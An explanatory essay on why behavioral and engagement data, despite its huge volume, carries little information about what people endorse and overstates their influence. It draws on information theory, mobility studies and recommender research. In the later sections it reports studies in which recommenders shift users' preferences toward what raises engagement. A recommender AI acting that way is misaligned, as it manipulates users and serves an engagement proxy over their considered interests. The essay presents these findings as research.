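# Behavioral and engagement data as human input: how much preference it carries and why its volume overstates human influence

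## What it means to count data as human input

Behavioral data are records of what people do, or where they are, that devices and online services collect while people use them. A *behavioral data stream* is a continuous record of such data, including clicks, viewing time, location and phone sensor readings. Some entries are *engagement signals*, which are recorded reactions to a particular item, such as a like, a reply, a share or the seconds someone spent on a video. Companies use these records to decide what to show people and which of two designs to keep. Because people's actions generate many of these records, the data look like a form of human input, comparable to a vote or a purchase. Whether they should count as human input depends on how much they convey about what people want and whether anything happens as a result.

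If an analyst measured people's influence over the institutions and software around them by totaling the information they send, that influence would appear greater than ever. A vote for one of eight candidates carries three bits, as Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has pointed out. *Mobile data traffic outlook*, from the Swedish network equipment maker Ericsson, puts the average smartphone's mobile traffic at 22 gigabytes a month at the end of 2025, counting both directions. Ericsson's *Analysis of traffic profiles*, based on one week of measurements in a few networks, puts the outgoing share at about 8 percent. Together, these figures imply that a phone sends roughly 59 megabytes a day, or nearly half a billion bits. The estimate is crude, and photos, calls and backups make up much of the total, but a refined estimate would still be far larger than three bits.

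The count will also keep rising. Ericsson's *The rise of uplink demand in AI-driven mobile networks* (2026) reports that outgoing traffic grew faster than incoming traffic for 43 of 55 operators in 2025, and forecasts that smart glasses will stream camera, audio and sensor data to AI services at 1 to 10 megabits a second. At 1 megabit a second, the glasses would send as much data in eight minutes as the phone does in a whole day, even if the wearer expressed no preference in that time.

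### Why anyone wants such a measure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the serious concern behind the demand for metrics of human influence. It argues that the economy, culture and states serve human interests fairly well because they depend on people, and that AI could gradually remove this dependence without revolting. People steer these systems explicitly by voting, buying, striking or boycotting. They also steer them implicitly because the systems need human labor and thought. For example, a government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and willing. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of steering weaken. The usual indicators might not show this, since output could grow quickly while human preferences guided less and less of it.

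Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether citizens can follow it, among other things. They concede that many of these systems have no external reference point to measure against. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still asks for a formal framework that would clearly define gradual disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in how people use chatbots, and treats societal disempowerment as more permanent and more structural than the kind it studies.

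Kulveit and colleagues do not include a tally of bits among their metrics, but their argument leaves room for one. They hold that implicit preferences, which consumers reveal by what they do, drive most of the economy. If people steer the economy through their behavior, a record of that behavior looks like a record of steering. Bits also provide a common unit, which the proposed metrics lack. A click and a ballot can both be converted into bits, but nobody knows how to add AI's share of GDP to the complexity of a tax code.

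Kulveit and colleagues list product recommendation among the choices that people have already begun to hand over to algorithms, and they say that recommendation algorithms have made content more addictive. A click on a recommended item therefore reflects both the person's behavior and the algorithm's influence. An index that counted all such clicks as human influence could rise because people were handing more choices to algorithms, which is the shift it was meant to detect.

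### Raw bits, entropy and mutual information

Part of the confusion comes from the word "bit", which covers quantities that differ enormously in size.

*Raw bits* are the size of a record as a device stores or sends it, whatever the record is about. Leith (2021), in *Mobile Handset Privacy*, measured what two phones sent to Apple and Google while idle, with optional data sharing switched off. The Google Pixel sent about 1 megabyte every twelve hours and the iPhone 52 kilobytes. Neither phone was in use, so the roughly twentyfold difference came from how the two companies wrote their software. Google disputed the comparison, and Leith traced the disagreement to whether one counts the headers that networks attach to each packet. Raw totals contain a lot of such bookkeeping data.

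*Entropy* is the average uncertainty in a variable, and so the most that learning its value can tell anyone. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined it for a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x):

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Suppose a viewer watches short videos for an hour, 120 clips of about half a minute each, and we record only whether they watched each clip to the end. If they finish half the clips, in no predictable pattern, each entry has an entropy of 1 bit. If they finish nine in ten, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, because "finished" is usually the right guess. If they finish every clip, it is zero. The platform's log may use a thousand bytes per entry in all three cases. Shannon gives the extreme example of a machine that computes the digits of π. Its output never ends, but its entropy is zero because a second machine could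 produce the same digits without receiving anything. Similarly, the name of a clip adds little or no information when it is sent back to the server that chose the clip.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another. In symbols,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Shannon used this difference to say how much a noisy line really transmits, and his example guards against an easy mistake. A line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and noise corrupts one in a hundred. It is tempting to credit the line with 990 bits. But the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and that ignorance costs 81 bits a second, which leaves 919. Now let the noise grow until the received digits have nothing to do with the sent ones. Half of them still match by luck,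 so a count of matches would credit the line with 500 bits a second when it transmits none. The receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. Likewise, if a viewer likes half of the clips, a signal that agrees with the viewer's liking half of the time carries no information about it.

*Preference content* is the mutual information I(X;Y) between what the person endorses, X, and a data stream, Y. The remaining uncertainty H(X|Y) is never negative, so I(X;Y) can never exceed H(X), however large the stream is. If X is whether the viewer endorses having seen each of the 120 clips, yes or no, the hour's data can carry at most 120 bits about it. A finer question, such as a rating from 0 to 100 for each clip, would have a higher limit. An estimate of preference content therefore means little until its author states which question about the person it answers.

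### Why a bit count is silent about preference

Shannon wrote on his first page that messages often refer to something, but that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telephone line must carry any message a caller might choose, so its design depends on the range of possible messages and how likely each one is. The mathematician Warren Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, concluded that a message heavy with meaning and one that is pure nonsense can be exactly equal as information. In an engagement log, a like that a viewer gives after some thought takes up the same space as a like from a slipped thumb.

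Information theory is still useful here. Weaver cautioned that the engineering side may bear on the semantic side, and it does so through mutual information, because whoever applies the measure chooses the two variables. If one of them is endorsement, the formula measures how many bits the stream carries about endorsement. But the endorsement data has to come from a source other than the stream. Someone must first find out what at least some people approve of, and then test how well the stream predicts it.

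### Revealed, stated and reflective preference

Platforms often infer preferences directly from behavior. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares them to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of chips, infers that the guest wants more, and keeps refilling it. The host means well but leaves the guest worse off, having eaten more than they wanted.

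The host relied on *revealed preference*, a preference inferred from what someone does. If a viewer finishes nearly every clip of strangers quarrelling, the inference is that they want more quarrels. A *stated preference* is one that a person reports when asked. In a short on-screen survey, the same viewer asks for more cooking. Such answers have their own faults, since people reply in haste or give the answer that flatters them. A *reflective preference* is what someone wants after consideration, including what they want their own habits to be. After thinking it over, the viewer decides to watch two cooking clips an evening and then put the phone away, a preference that the viewing log didn't show and the survey had no way to record.

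A person *endorses* an outcome if, on reflection, they approve of getting it or getting more of it. Endorsement applies to particular things, so it is easier to test than a person's whole outlook. Our viewer endorses Tuesday's clip about bread but not the forty minutes that came after it.

Revealed preference can be a good guide. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that the calculus tutorial with the most views might simply be the best one, and they compare such cases to a bowl of salad, which a host can usually refill without harm. Clickbait, by contrast, can draw many views and be worth little to anyone. Their formal model of viewing assumes that a person's actual preferences are those of the long-run, thoughtful self. A critic may reject that choice of which self should count, but some such choice is unavoidable, because the same log can show that the quarrel-watching viewer is satisfied by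 one standard and badly served by another.

### Influence

*Influence* is how much outcomes would have differed if people's preferences had differed, a relation philosophers call counterfactual dependence. Suppose a town votes on closing a street to cars, but the council intends to close it however people vote. Even if the ballots express the town's wishes perfectly, they have no influence. The test has to cover groups as well as individuals, because the result of a landslide depends on the voters taken together even though no single ballot changes it.

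People can also have influence without transmitting any data. Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments must consider that soldiers and police might refuse an order. This possibility restrains a government even in years when nobody refuses, and a count of transmitted bits would miss it. Such a count can therefore overstate influence by including records that change nothing, or understate it by missing influence that leaves no record.

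The party host's refills did depend on the guest's behavior, because a guest who ate less would have received fewer chips. But two guests who eat the same amount get the same refill, even if one is delighted and the other hopes somebody will move the bowl, so their reflective preferences have no influence on the host. A feed can likewise respond to every swipe without responding to what people would prefer on reflection, so responsiveness to behavior is poor evidence that people are getting what they want.

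Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. If a feed has led its viewers to want what it shows them, their endorsement is partly a product of the feed. The counterfactual must then be one where their preferences differ for some reason outside the feed.

Researchers have tried to measure influence directly, sometimes in bits. In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues proposed a quantity called empowerment, the most information an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead treats human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, and compares the resulting metrics with Klyubin's. Both approaches look at what a person can bring about, and neither depends on the size of a log.

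### What an estimate has to answer

Anyone who wants to count a behavioral data stream as human input has to settle how much of the data comes from the person, how much of that expresses endorsement, and how much of that endorsement changes an outcome.

For the hour of video, the log lists 120 clips that the platform picked, along with the time, the phone's model and perhaps its battery level. The clips are *exposure*, meaning what the system showed the person rather than what the person chose or noticed. The viewer supplied the timing of the swipes and possibly a few likes. Some data streams may contain no human act. Joseph Taylor and four other Android users allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2021) against Google that their phones transmitted data while lying on the nightstand, in transfers "not initiated by any action of the user".

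After isolating the viewer's own contribution, the analyst still has to compare the swipes and likes with what the viewer would approve of on reflection. A viewer might stop a clip at the same second out of boredom, habit or dislike, or because the doorbell rang.

The answers so far can be expressed in bits, but a measurement in bits doesn't show whether an outcome changed. That requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if viewers had wanted something else. For example, a platform might learn exactly which clips its viewers endorse, use that knowledge to price its advertising, and leave the feed unchanged.

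## What platforms record and how much of it a person produces

To work out how much of a record comes from a person, an analyst needs to know which streams it contains and what causes a new entry in each. Some entries appear because a person did something, but many others appear because a timer ran out or the service displayed something. The table covers the streams that platforms and connected devices commonly collect. Conversations with AI assistants also belong on such a list.

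| Stream | What causes an entry | What the person contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and page views | A tap, though apps also log items they merely display | The choice to tap |
| Viewing time | An item entering and leaving the screen | The moment of leaving |
| Likes, comments, shares | A tap or a typed message | The reaction and any words |
| Searches | A typed or spoken query | The words, unless the person took a suggestion |
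| Purchases | A payment | The choice, except in automatic renewals |
| Location | Usually a timer or a change of cell tower | Being somewhere |
| Wearables | A timer, often several times a second | A pulse, movement, sleep |
| Connected cars | A timer, or an event such as hard braking | The driving, by whoever is at the wheel |
| Televisions | A timer, when software samples the screen to identify the program | Leaving the program on, or being in the room while someone else does |

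Most streams in the lower half of the table are recorded on a timer. A watch that takes one reading a second makes 86,400 entries a day however active its owner is, and an engineer can double that number by changing a setting. Ranking streams by size therefore puts a person's pulse during sleep far above their searches.

### The volumes that companies publish

Companies seldom say how much they record per person, but the amount can be roughly estimated for LinkedIn. BigDATAwire's *LinkedIn Introduces Northguard, Its Replacement for Kafka* (2025) reports that the system carrying LinkedIn's internal data handles more than 32 trillion records and 17 petabytes a day, for 1.2 billion users. That averages about 27,000 records and 14 megabytes per user per day, although many of those users don't open the site on a given day. This is far more records than anyone produces by clicking. The system also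 serves LinkedIn's internal software, so much of the total is presumably data that programs send to each other.

In 2010, according to BigDATAwire, LinkedIn had 90 million members and was struggling to load about a billion files a day, or 11 per member. The count per member has since risen more than two-thousandfold, though the comparison is loose because the earlier figure counts files and the later one counts records. It is very unlikely that members now have two thousand times as much to say.

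Meta reports that Facebook's feed uses thousands of signals and more than 100 prediction models to rank posts from friends, groups and followed pages. Some of the signals are things the user does, such as liking, commenting, clicking, or lingering on a photo. Others are the phone's battery level and signal strength, a photo's width and height in pixels, the number of members in a group, and the likes a post has received from other people. The number of signals is therefore not a count of what one person has conveyed.

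Meta also reports that the same action can mean different things for different people. For some people a like is strong evidence that they valued a post, but time spent reading may be a better guide for those who never use the like button.

### Sorting signals on four scales

*Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, offers the most convenient scheme for sorting these signals. It places them on four scales. The impulsive-to-deliberative scale describes the user's state of mind, and the effortless-to-onerous scale covers the time, attention and steps that an action takes. The inferred-to-stated scale describes how the preference reaches the platform, and the ambiguous-to-clear scale describes how confidently anyone can say what the signal means. The table shows where the institute's own examples fall, with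 a dash where it gives none.

| Signal | State of mind | Effort | How expressed | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | – | – | Inferred | Ambiguous |
| Click | – | Effortless | Inferred | Ambiguous |
| Like | Impulsive, if the user skipped most of the video | Effortless | – | Ambiguous |
| Reshare | Impulsive, if the user never opened the link | Effortless | Inferred | Ambiguous |
| Long watch time | Deliberative | Onerous | – | Ambiguous |
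| Long comment | Deliberative | Onerous | – | Ambiguous |
| Follow | – | – | – | Ambiguous |
| Purchase | – | – | Stated | Ambiguous |
| User controls | Deliberative | – | Stated | Clear |
| Survey answer | Deliberative | Onerous, if long | Stated | Clear |

The institute classes likes, follows and purchases as ambiguous, although people often treat them as the reliable part of the data. People buy things on impulse, and they follow accounts they dislike to keep an eye on them. Creators urge their followers to like a post because they think the algorithm will reward it, and retailers offer entry into a contest in return for a review. The institute labels a purchase "stated", where an economist would call it a revealed preference, but its more important point is that buying something doesn't prove the buyer is glad to have it.

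Some of the placements are debatable. The institute puts long watch time at the deliberative end, but its example of impulsive behavior is scrolling through a feed for a long time. People watch short-video feeds by scrolling, so the same hour belongs at both ends. The institute also counts long-term retention, meaning that people keep using a service, as a clear signal. This needs qualification, because someone may return to an app for years out of habit or because their friends are on it.

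The scales are based on examples and judgment rather than measurement, so an analyst can't use them to work out how many bits a signal carries, but they can help decide which streams to distrust. The clear signals mostly require a person to stop and tell the platform something, which people rarely do, while the ambiguous ones accumulate as people use the app. Most sensor data doesn't fit on the scales. A pulse reading, for example, takes no effort and is neither impulsive nor deliberative, because the wearer hasn't done anything.

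### From stored size to information

From here on, the viewer swipes faster than before and gets through 200 short videos in the hour, at 18 seconds each. If the platform logs 2,000 bytes per video, the log for that hour holds 200 × 2,000 × 8 = 3.2 million raw bits. Real figures vary, but LinkedIn's records average about 530 bytes, so 2,000 bytes is roughly four such records.

Much of this is repetition. The phone model, app version, language and account number are the same in all 200 entries, so a file compression program would in effect store them once. More generally, the better the program can predict an entry from the earlier ones, the fewer bits it needs to store it. Entropy sets the limit on how far the data can be compressed.

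Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, measured that limit for people's movements. They analyzed three months of mobile phone billing records, which note the nearest tower whenever a customer uses the phone, for 45,000 people who used their phones frequently. They then estimated how uncertain each person's location was in the next hour. If people had moved at random among the places they visited, each hourly update would have carried about 6 bits, enough to pick one tower out of 64. When the researchers accounted for how often each person visited each place, in what order and for how long, the typical figure fell to 0.8 bits, equivalent to an even choice among 1.74 places.

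At 0.8 bits an hour, a day of movement carries about 19 bits. A phone that stores its coordinates every second, at an assumed 16 bytes a reading, uses 11 million bits to record the same day. The two figures are not fully comparable, because coordinates can distinguish a bakery from the bank next door, while a cell tower's area averages about 3 square kilometers. But the extra detail could not plausibly account for such a large difference.

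Song and colleagues estimated the entropy using the idea behind Lempel–Ziv, a common family of file compressors. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Predictability of Complex Systems*. Starting from each hour in the record, a program finds the shortest run of places that has not occurred before. Long runs mean that the person keeps repeating old patterns. The entropy is roughly the logarithm of the record's length, divided by the average length of these runs. In a complete three-month record of some 2,160 hours, an entropy of 0.8 bits means that the average run lasts about 14 hours before it differs from every earlier sequence.

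The billing records were far from complete, because a typical customer's location was unknown in about 70 percent of hours. Song and colleagues extrapolated to a full record and checked the method on 100 people whose location they had for every hour. They then converted entropy into a limit on prediction with Fano's inequality, which in its limiting case reads

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

Here S is the entropy, N is the number of places, Π is the largest share of hours that any program could predict correctly, and H(Π) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability Π. The study put Π at 93 percent. With Π = 0.93 and N = 64, the right-hand side is 0.37 + 0.42 = 0.79 bits, so the published figures are consistent.

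People usually quote the 93 percent, which needs more care than the 0.8 bits. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, studied location data from 604 participants in a Copenhagen study that gave students smartphones. Using hourly steps and areas similar in size to Song's, they found that a program that always guessed "same place as now" was right 88 percent of the time, while the limit for any program was about 95 percent. Nearly all of the predictability came from people staying put. When they ignored how long people stayed and predicted only where each would go next, the limit dropped to about 71 percent. Researchers at the University of Nottingham, who allowed for real-world constraints on movement, put the limit 11 to 24 percent below earlier claims.

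These corrections matter for predicting a journey, but they don't add information to the hourly record. The regularity also doesn't depend on commutes and bedtimes. *Entropy and the Predictability of Online Life* (2013) reports almost identical behavior among players of the online game Pardus. A player could have been in any of 64 sectors, but knowing the player's previous location typically reduced the uncertainty to the equivalent of fewer than four equally likely sectors.

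Faster sampling also adds little information because people are almost always where they were a moment ago. Ikanovic and Mollgaard conjectured that predictions of a person's next location approach certainty as the time between samples shrinks, and their data supported this. Suppose someone changes place eight times a day. A phone that checks every minute instead of every hour makes 1,440 entries instead of 24. Apart from catching brief stops, the extra entries only give a more exact time for each move. This adds at most log₂ 60, or about 6 bits, per move, so a record sixty times as long contains at most about 47 more bits.

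The same arithmetic applies to a finger on a screen. If an app reads the finger's position ten times as often, the record of a swipe becomes ten times as long, but the time of the swipe gains at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of precision. Most of the extra data is tremor and sensor error. Compression alone can't correct for this, because noise is unpredictable and a lossless compressor has to keep it. The compressed file can therefore stay large for reasons unrelated to what the person meant to do.

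### The ceiling on human output

Separating what people mean to do from noise requires some idea of which differences count. Zheng and Meister (2024) faced this problem in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* when they measured how much information human behavior carries. Measuring a movement more finely increases its entropy, so a total for "everything a person does in a second" depends on the precision of the measurement. They solved this by giving the person a task. When a typist copies a manuscript, pressing different keys counts as different actions, but a keystroke that takes 91 milliseconds counts the same as one that takes 92.

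An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At five characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. It is tempting to credit each keystroke with the 5 or 6 bits needed to single out one key on a keyboard. But English is so predictable that a letter carries only about 1 bit, an estimate that goes back to Shannon, which leaves

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

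Expert typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to type random characters.

To test whether finger speed limits the rate at which people process information, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded after inspecting it. One record holder memorized one of roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second with little movement involved. The record holder for memorizing binary digits memorized 1,467 in five minutes, or 4.9 bits a second. Zheng and Meister regard 10 bits a second as a ballpark figure, and some activities in their survey exceed it, including speech at 39 and recognizing objects at a glance at 30 to 50.

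At 10 bits a second, a person can produce 36,000 bits of behavior in an hour. The log of the video hour is 89 times larger, so the viewer's deliberate behavior could account for at most 1.1 percent of it. Even at 50 bits a second, the share would be below 6 percent.

The main objection to the estimate is that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including them would produce a "vastly higher bit rate", and he and J. Andrew Pruszynski developed the point in a published comment. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarizes their view as being that deliberate thinking may well be as slow as the estimate implies, but that unconscious control of movement handles most of the information that passes through a person. Sauerbrei did call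 the argument for the estimate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

Given this objection, the 36,000 bits are a ceiling only on what the viewer could have deliberately expressed in the hour. A motion sensor on the wrist or a camera trained on the face can also record bodily activity that the viewer did not deliberately choose, and some of that activity might reveal whether the viewer is enjoying the video.

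Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, notes that all of these rates come from people acting through an ordinary body on a fixed task. Whether the brain forms plans or meanings faster than that is still an empirical question, and it matters for brain implants. A platform that records only taps and swipes can't observe any such faster activity.

The realistic number is lower for other reasons. Zheng and Meister note that people reach their full capacity of 10 bits a second only under special conditions, such as professional typing or competitive gaming. The New York Times describes a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers in which the average typist managed 51 words a minute, which by the same calculation is about 4 bits a second. Watching videos demands less. If a viewer swipes every 18 seconds on average, the time of a swipe to the nearest second can carry at most about 6 bits, whatever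 the pattern. Over 200 videos that is at most 1,200 bits, plus a little for any likes. This estimate assumes one-second precision because a viewer probably doesn't intend anything finer.

### What sensor data reveals

A data stream can carry few bits and still reveal a lot about someone. Song and colleagues found that people spent about 60 percent of their time in their two most visited places, typically home and work, and that at night they were in their usual place for that hour about 90 percent of the time. A few weeks of phone records therefore show where someone lives and works, partly because the records have low entropy. An address takes few bits to specify and rarely changes, so the hundredth night at home adds almost nothing to what the first ten showed.

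The best-known early demonstration with online behavior is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, published in 2013 by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel. They used the Facebook likes of about 58,000 American volunteers to predict traits that the volunteers had reported separately. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85 percent of the time. The likes that best predicted high intelligence included one for curly fries, though the people who clicked it were presumably only expressing a view about the food.

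Some traits show up less clearly. Ikanovic and Mollgaard compared the predictability of people's movements with a personality questionnaire and found a significant link only with extroversion, a correlation of −0.13. If both quantities follow roughly normal distributions, the formula −½ log₂(1 − 0.13²) gives the mutual information as about 0.01 bits, so a predictability score computed from years of location data carried almost no information about whether someone was outgoing.

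Knowing someone's traits can help a platform guess what they want. A viewer who lives near a ski resort is more likely than most to enjoy skiing videos, so the viewer's address has some preference content even if the viewer never mentioned skiing. But the guess is based on what similar people tend to like. If the viewer has come to hate skiing, the address won't reflect that, and the platform's guess will stay the same until the viewer does something that shows the dislike.

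When people say what they want, they choose what to say and can take it back. Jiang writes that a brain implant may detect a word that a person is considering but has not decided to say, or a preference that the person is unwilling to express. Jiang argues that such a signal counts as communication only if the person selects, recognizes and authorizes it. Location records involve none of these steps. A phone logs the same trip to the office whether the commuter loves her job or is desperate to leave it.

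## Separating the person's choices from what the system showed

A viewer can react only to the clips that a platform shows. The log of the video hour therefore reflects both the viewer and the *recommender*, the software that picks what comes next. If 60 of the 200 clips are about cooking, the viewer may love cooking, or the recommender may have had a lot of cooking clips available. We can't tell which from the list of clips alone. People are also more likely to click an item at the top of a page than the same item lower down, and they may "watch" a clip merely because it started by itself.

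*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one of China's largest short-video platforms. Each video fills the screen, plays automatically and repeats until the user swipes to the next one, so an unattended phone keeps adding viewing time. A typical user is shown about 400 videos a day in 1.8 hours, close to the pace of the viewer in our example, and stays with about 120 of them for five seconds or more.

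### The entropy of an action, given the exposure

Write E for the exposure, including each item's position and form, and A for what the person did. The entropy of the whole record splits into two parts:

H(E, A) = H(E) + H(A|E)

H(E), the uncertainty about the exposure, comes from the platform's selection. The person can contribute at most H(A|E) at that moment, which is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the exposure is known.

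Suppose an app opens with a video already playing and logs a view unless the user dismisses it within three seconds. If 95 percent of openings end in a view, H(A|E) is 0.29 bits. If the app instead opens with ten thumbnails and the user is equally likely to pick any of them, the click carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. That is nearly twelve times as much, although each event may take up one line in the log. Real menus fall short of this maximum. For example, if the top thumbnail gets 40 percent of clicks whatever it shows, the second gets 20 percent, the third gets 10 percent, and the other seven split the rest equally, the click carries 2.69 bits.

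If the viewer in the video hour stays for five seconds with 30 percent of the clips, like the typical user that Luo and colleagues describe, each yes-or-no entry has an average entropy of at most 0.88 bits, and the hour's 200 entries have at most 176 bits in total. The exact time of each swipe would add some information, but less than the earlier ceiling of 1,200 bits suggests. If the viewer usually swipes when a clip ends, anyone who knows the clip's length can guess when the swipe will come.

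H(A|E) is still only an upper limit on preference content, which here is the mutual information between the action and what the person endorses, X, once the exposure is known:

I(X;A|E) = H(A|E) − H(A|E,X)

If someone taps at random among the ten thumbnails, H(A|E) reaches its maximum of 3.32 bits, but the two terms on the right are equal, so the preference content is zero.

### Position and trust

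The classic measurements of how layout affects clicks come from web search. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eye movements as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. That could have been because Google put the better result first, so the researchers asked separate judges to rate the results. In a second phase with 22 students, they secretly swapped the top two results for some and reversed the whole list for others.

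When students in that second phase clicked just one of the top two results on an unaltered page, 19 of 20 clicks went to the first result if the judges had rated it more relevant, but only 2 of 7 went to the second if they had rated that one more relevant. On the swapped pages, 10 of 17 clicks still went to the first result when the second was better. These are small numbers from one university, but in all three cases most clicks went to the first result. Joachims and colleagues call the effect *trust bias*, because the students relied on Google's ordering even when they had looked at both results. Students who saw the reversed list also clicked on less relevant results on average. A click therefore means at most that an item looked better than the alternatives, since a person offered ten poor clips may still pick one.

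One remedy is to read clicks as comparisons. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, the analyst infers that they preferred the third. In the first phase, these inferences matched the judges' preferences 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 89.5 percent for the judges' agreement with one another. A different rule, that a clicked result beats the unclicked one just below it, scored 84.1 percent, but part of that accuracy came from Google's ranking rather than from the students. Always clicking the first link would have scored 62.4 percent under this rule, and its accuracy fell to 70 percent when the researchers reversed the list. The rule about skipped results scored 83 percent on the reversed list.

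Comparisons with skipped results can only contradict the order on the page, so a ranking system that trains on them tends to turn the order upside down. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, weighted each click instead by how likely the person was to have looked at that position. Their basic model is

P(click) = P(looked | position) × P(click | looked, relevance)

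The first factor is the *propensity*. If people look at the tenth result a tenth as often as the first, a click on the tenth counts ten times as much. To estimate propensities, the researchers ran an experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the engine swapped the top result with one at a random position among the first 21. The researchers used the drop in clicks when a top result moved down to estimate how much less attention the lower position received. The lowest estimate was about 12% of the attention at the top. Shuffling every ranking completely would also remove the bias, but it would give users worse results in the meantime.

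In the same paper's simulations, a learning program that took clicks at face value hardly improved as the number of clicks grew, because its errors came mainly from bias, which doesn't average out with more data. The program with propensity weights kept improving, approaching the performance of one trained on human ratings of every item. But with few clicks, the unweighted program did better, because a handful of heavily weighted clicks can distort what the weighted program learns.

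Weighting also requires that every relevant item had some chance of being seen, so it can't recover anyone's opinion of a clip that the platform never showed. The basic model assumes that position affects only whether people look, but the students in 2005 looked at both results and still favored the first. The researchers say the model can be extended to cover this. Weighting needs a complete record of exposure too, but Park (2026) found in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* that many clicks in a news app came from outside the logged recommendations.

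### How exposure changes later behavior

These corrections treat each click as a separate event. But recommenders retrain on clicks, so what a platform shows today affects what it shows next month and what people do then.

Luo and colleagues studied a 2022 campaign that backfired. A Chinese platform worked with 28 celebrities on short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of its users, it raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign week, and total use rose by 2.18 percent. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

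Luo and colleagues' explanation is that many users watched the boosted celebrity videos, and the recommender responded by serving more of them. Before the campaign, it had shown some users so few celebrity videos that it had little evidence of their interest. If this is right, the absence of clicks on a topic may only mean that the platform rarely offered it. Luo and colleagues describe the process as uncovering a hidden preference. That fairly describes what users watched, but the log didn't record whether someone watching at 3 a.m. would rather have been asleep. Because the platform assigned users at random, the two groups had similar tastes at the start, so the later difference between their logs began with the platform's decision to boost the videos.

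The preferences themselves may also change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this with simulated users whose tastes drift toward whatever they expect the feed to satisfy. They compared a recommender that maximized engagement one step at a time with one that maximized it over the long run. They scored the items users chose by the users' current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if the feed had picked items at random.

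| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender looks best when judged by the preferences it helped create and worst by the other two standards. An engagement log would record only its success. Adding the penalty reduced engagement somewhat but produced far better results by the other standards.

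The simulation shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Carroll and colleagues designed it so that shifting users' preferences could increase engagement, because users behaved more predictably in some regions of taste and predictable users engaged more. In such a case, H(A|E) can fall while engagement rises, so a log with more engagement would carry less information from each choice. They noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Their random feed is a useful baseline, but it influences people too, and they don't claim that every departure from it is harmful.

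### What X's algorithm did to whom people follow

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested for such changes in real people in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on one of two randomly assigned feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered posts and added some from other accounts. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Before it began, 24 percent of participants had used the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

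Switching the algorithmic feed on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved an index of opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, without significantly changing party allegiance or hostility toward the other party. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of these. The posts the algorithm showed are part of the explanation. It showed posts from political activists 27 percent more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organizations 58 percent less often.

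A follow looks like a deliberate request to see more of someone, so the results on following matter most for anyone counting behavioral data. Among 556 participants who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7 percent of those who moved to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed. Among political accounts, the effect was strongest for those of conservative activists. The researchers found no significant change in how many people followed liberal accounts or news outlets.

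These follows also shaped the chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people whom the researchers had moved to the algorithm would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed off it. Users who switched the algorithm off kept the accounts they already followed, which may be why switching it off changed so little. A chronological feed can therefore preserve the effects of an algorithm that its owner no longer uses, even though it seems to reflect only what the owner asked for.

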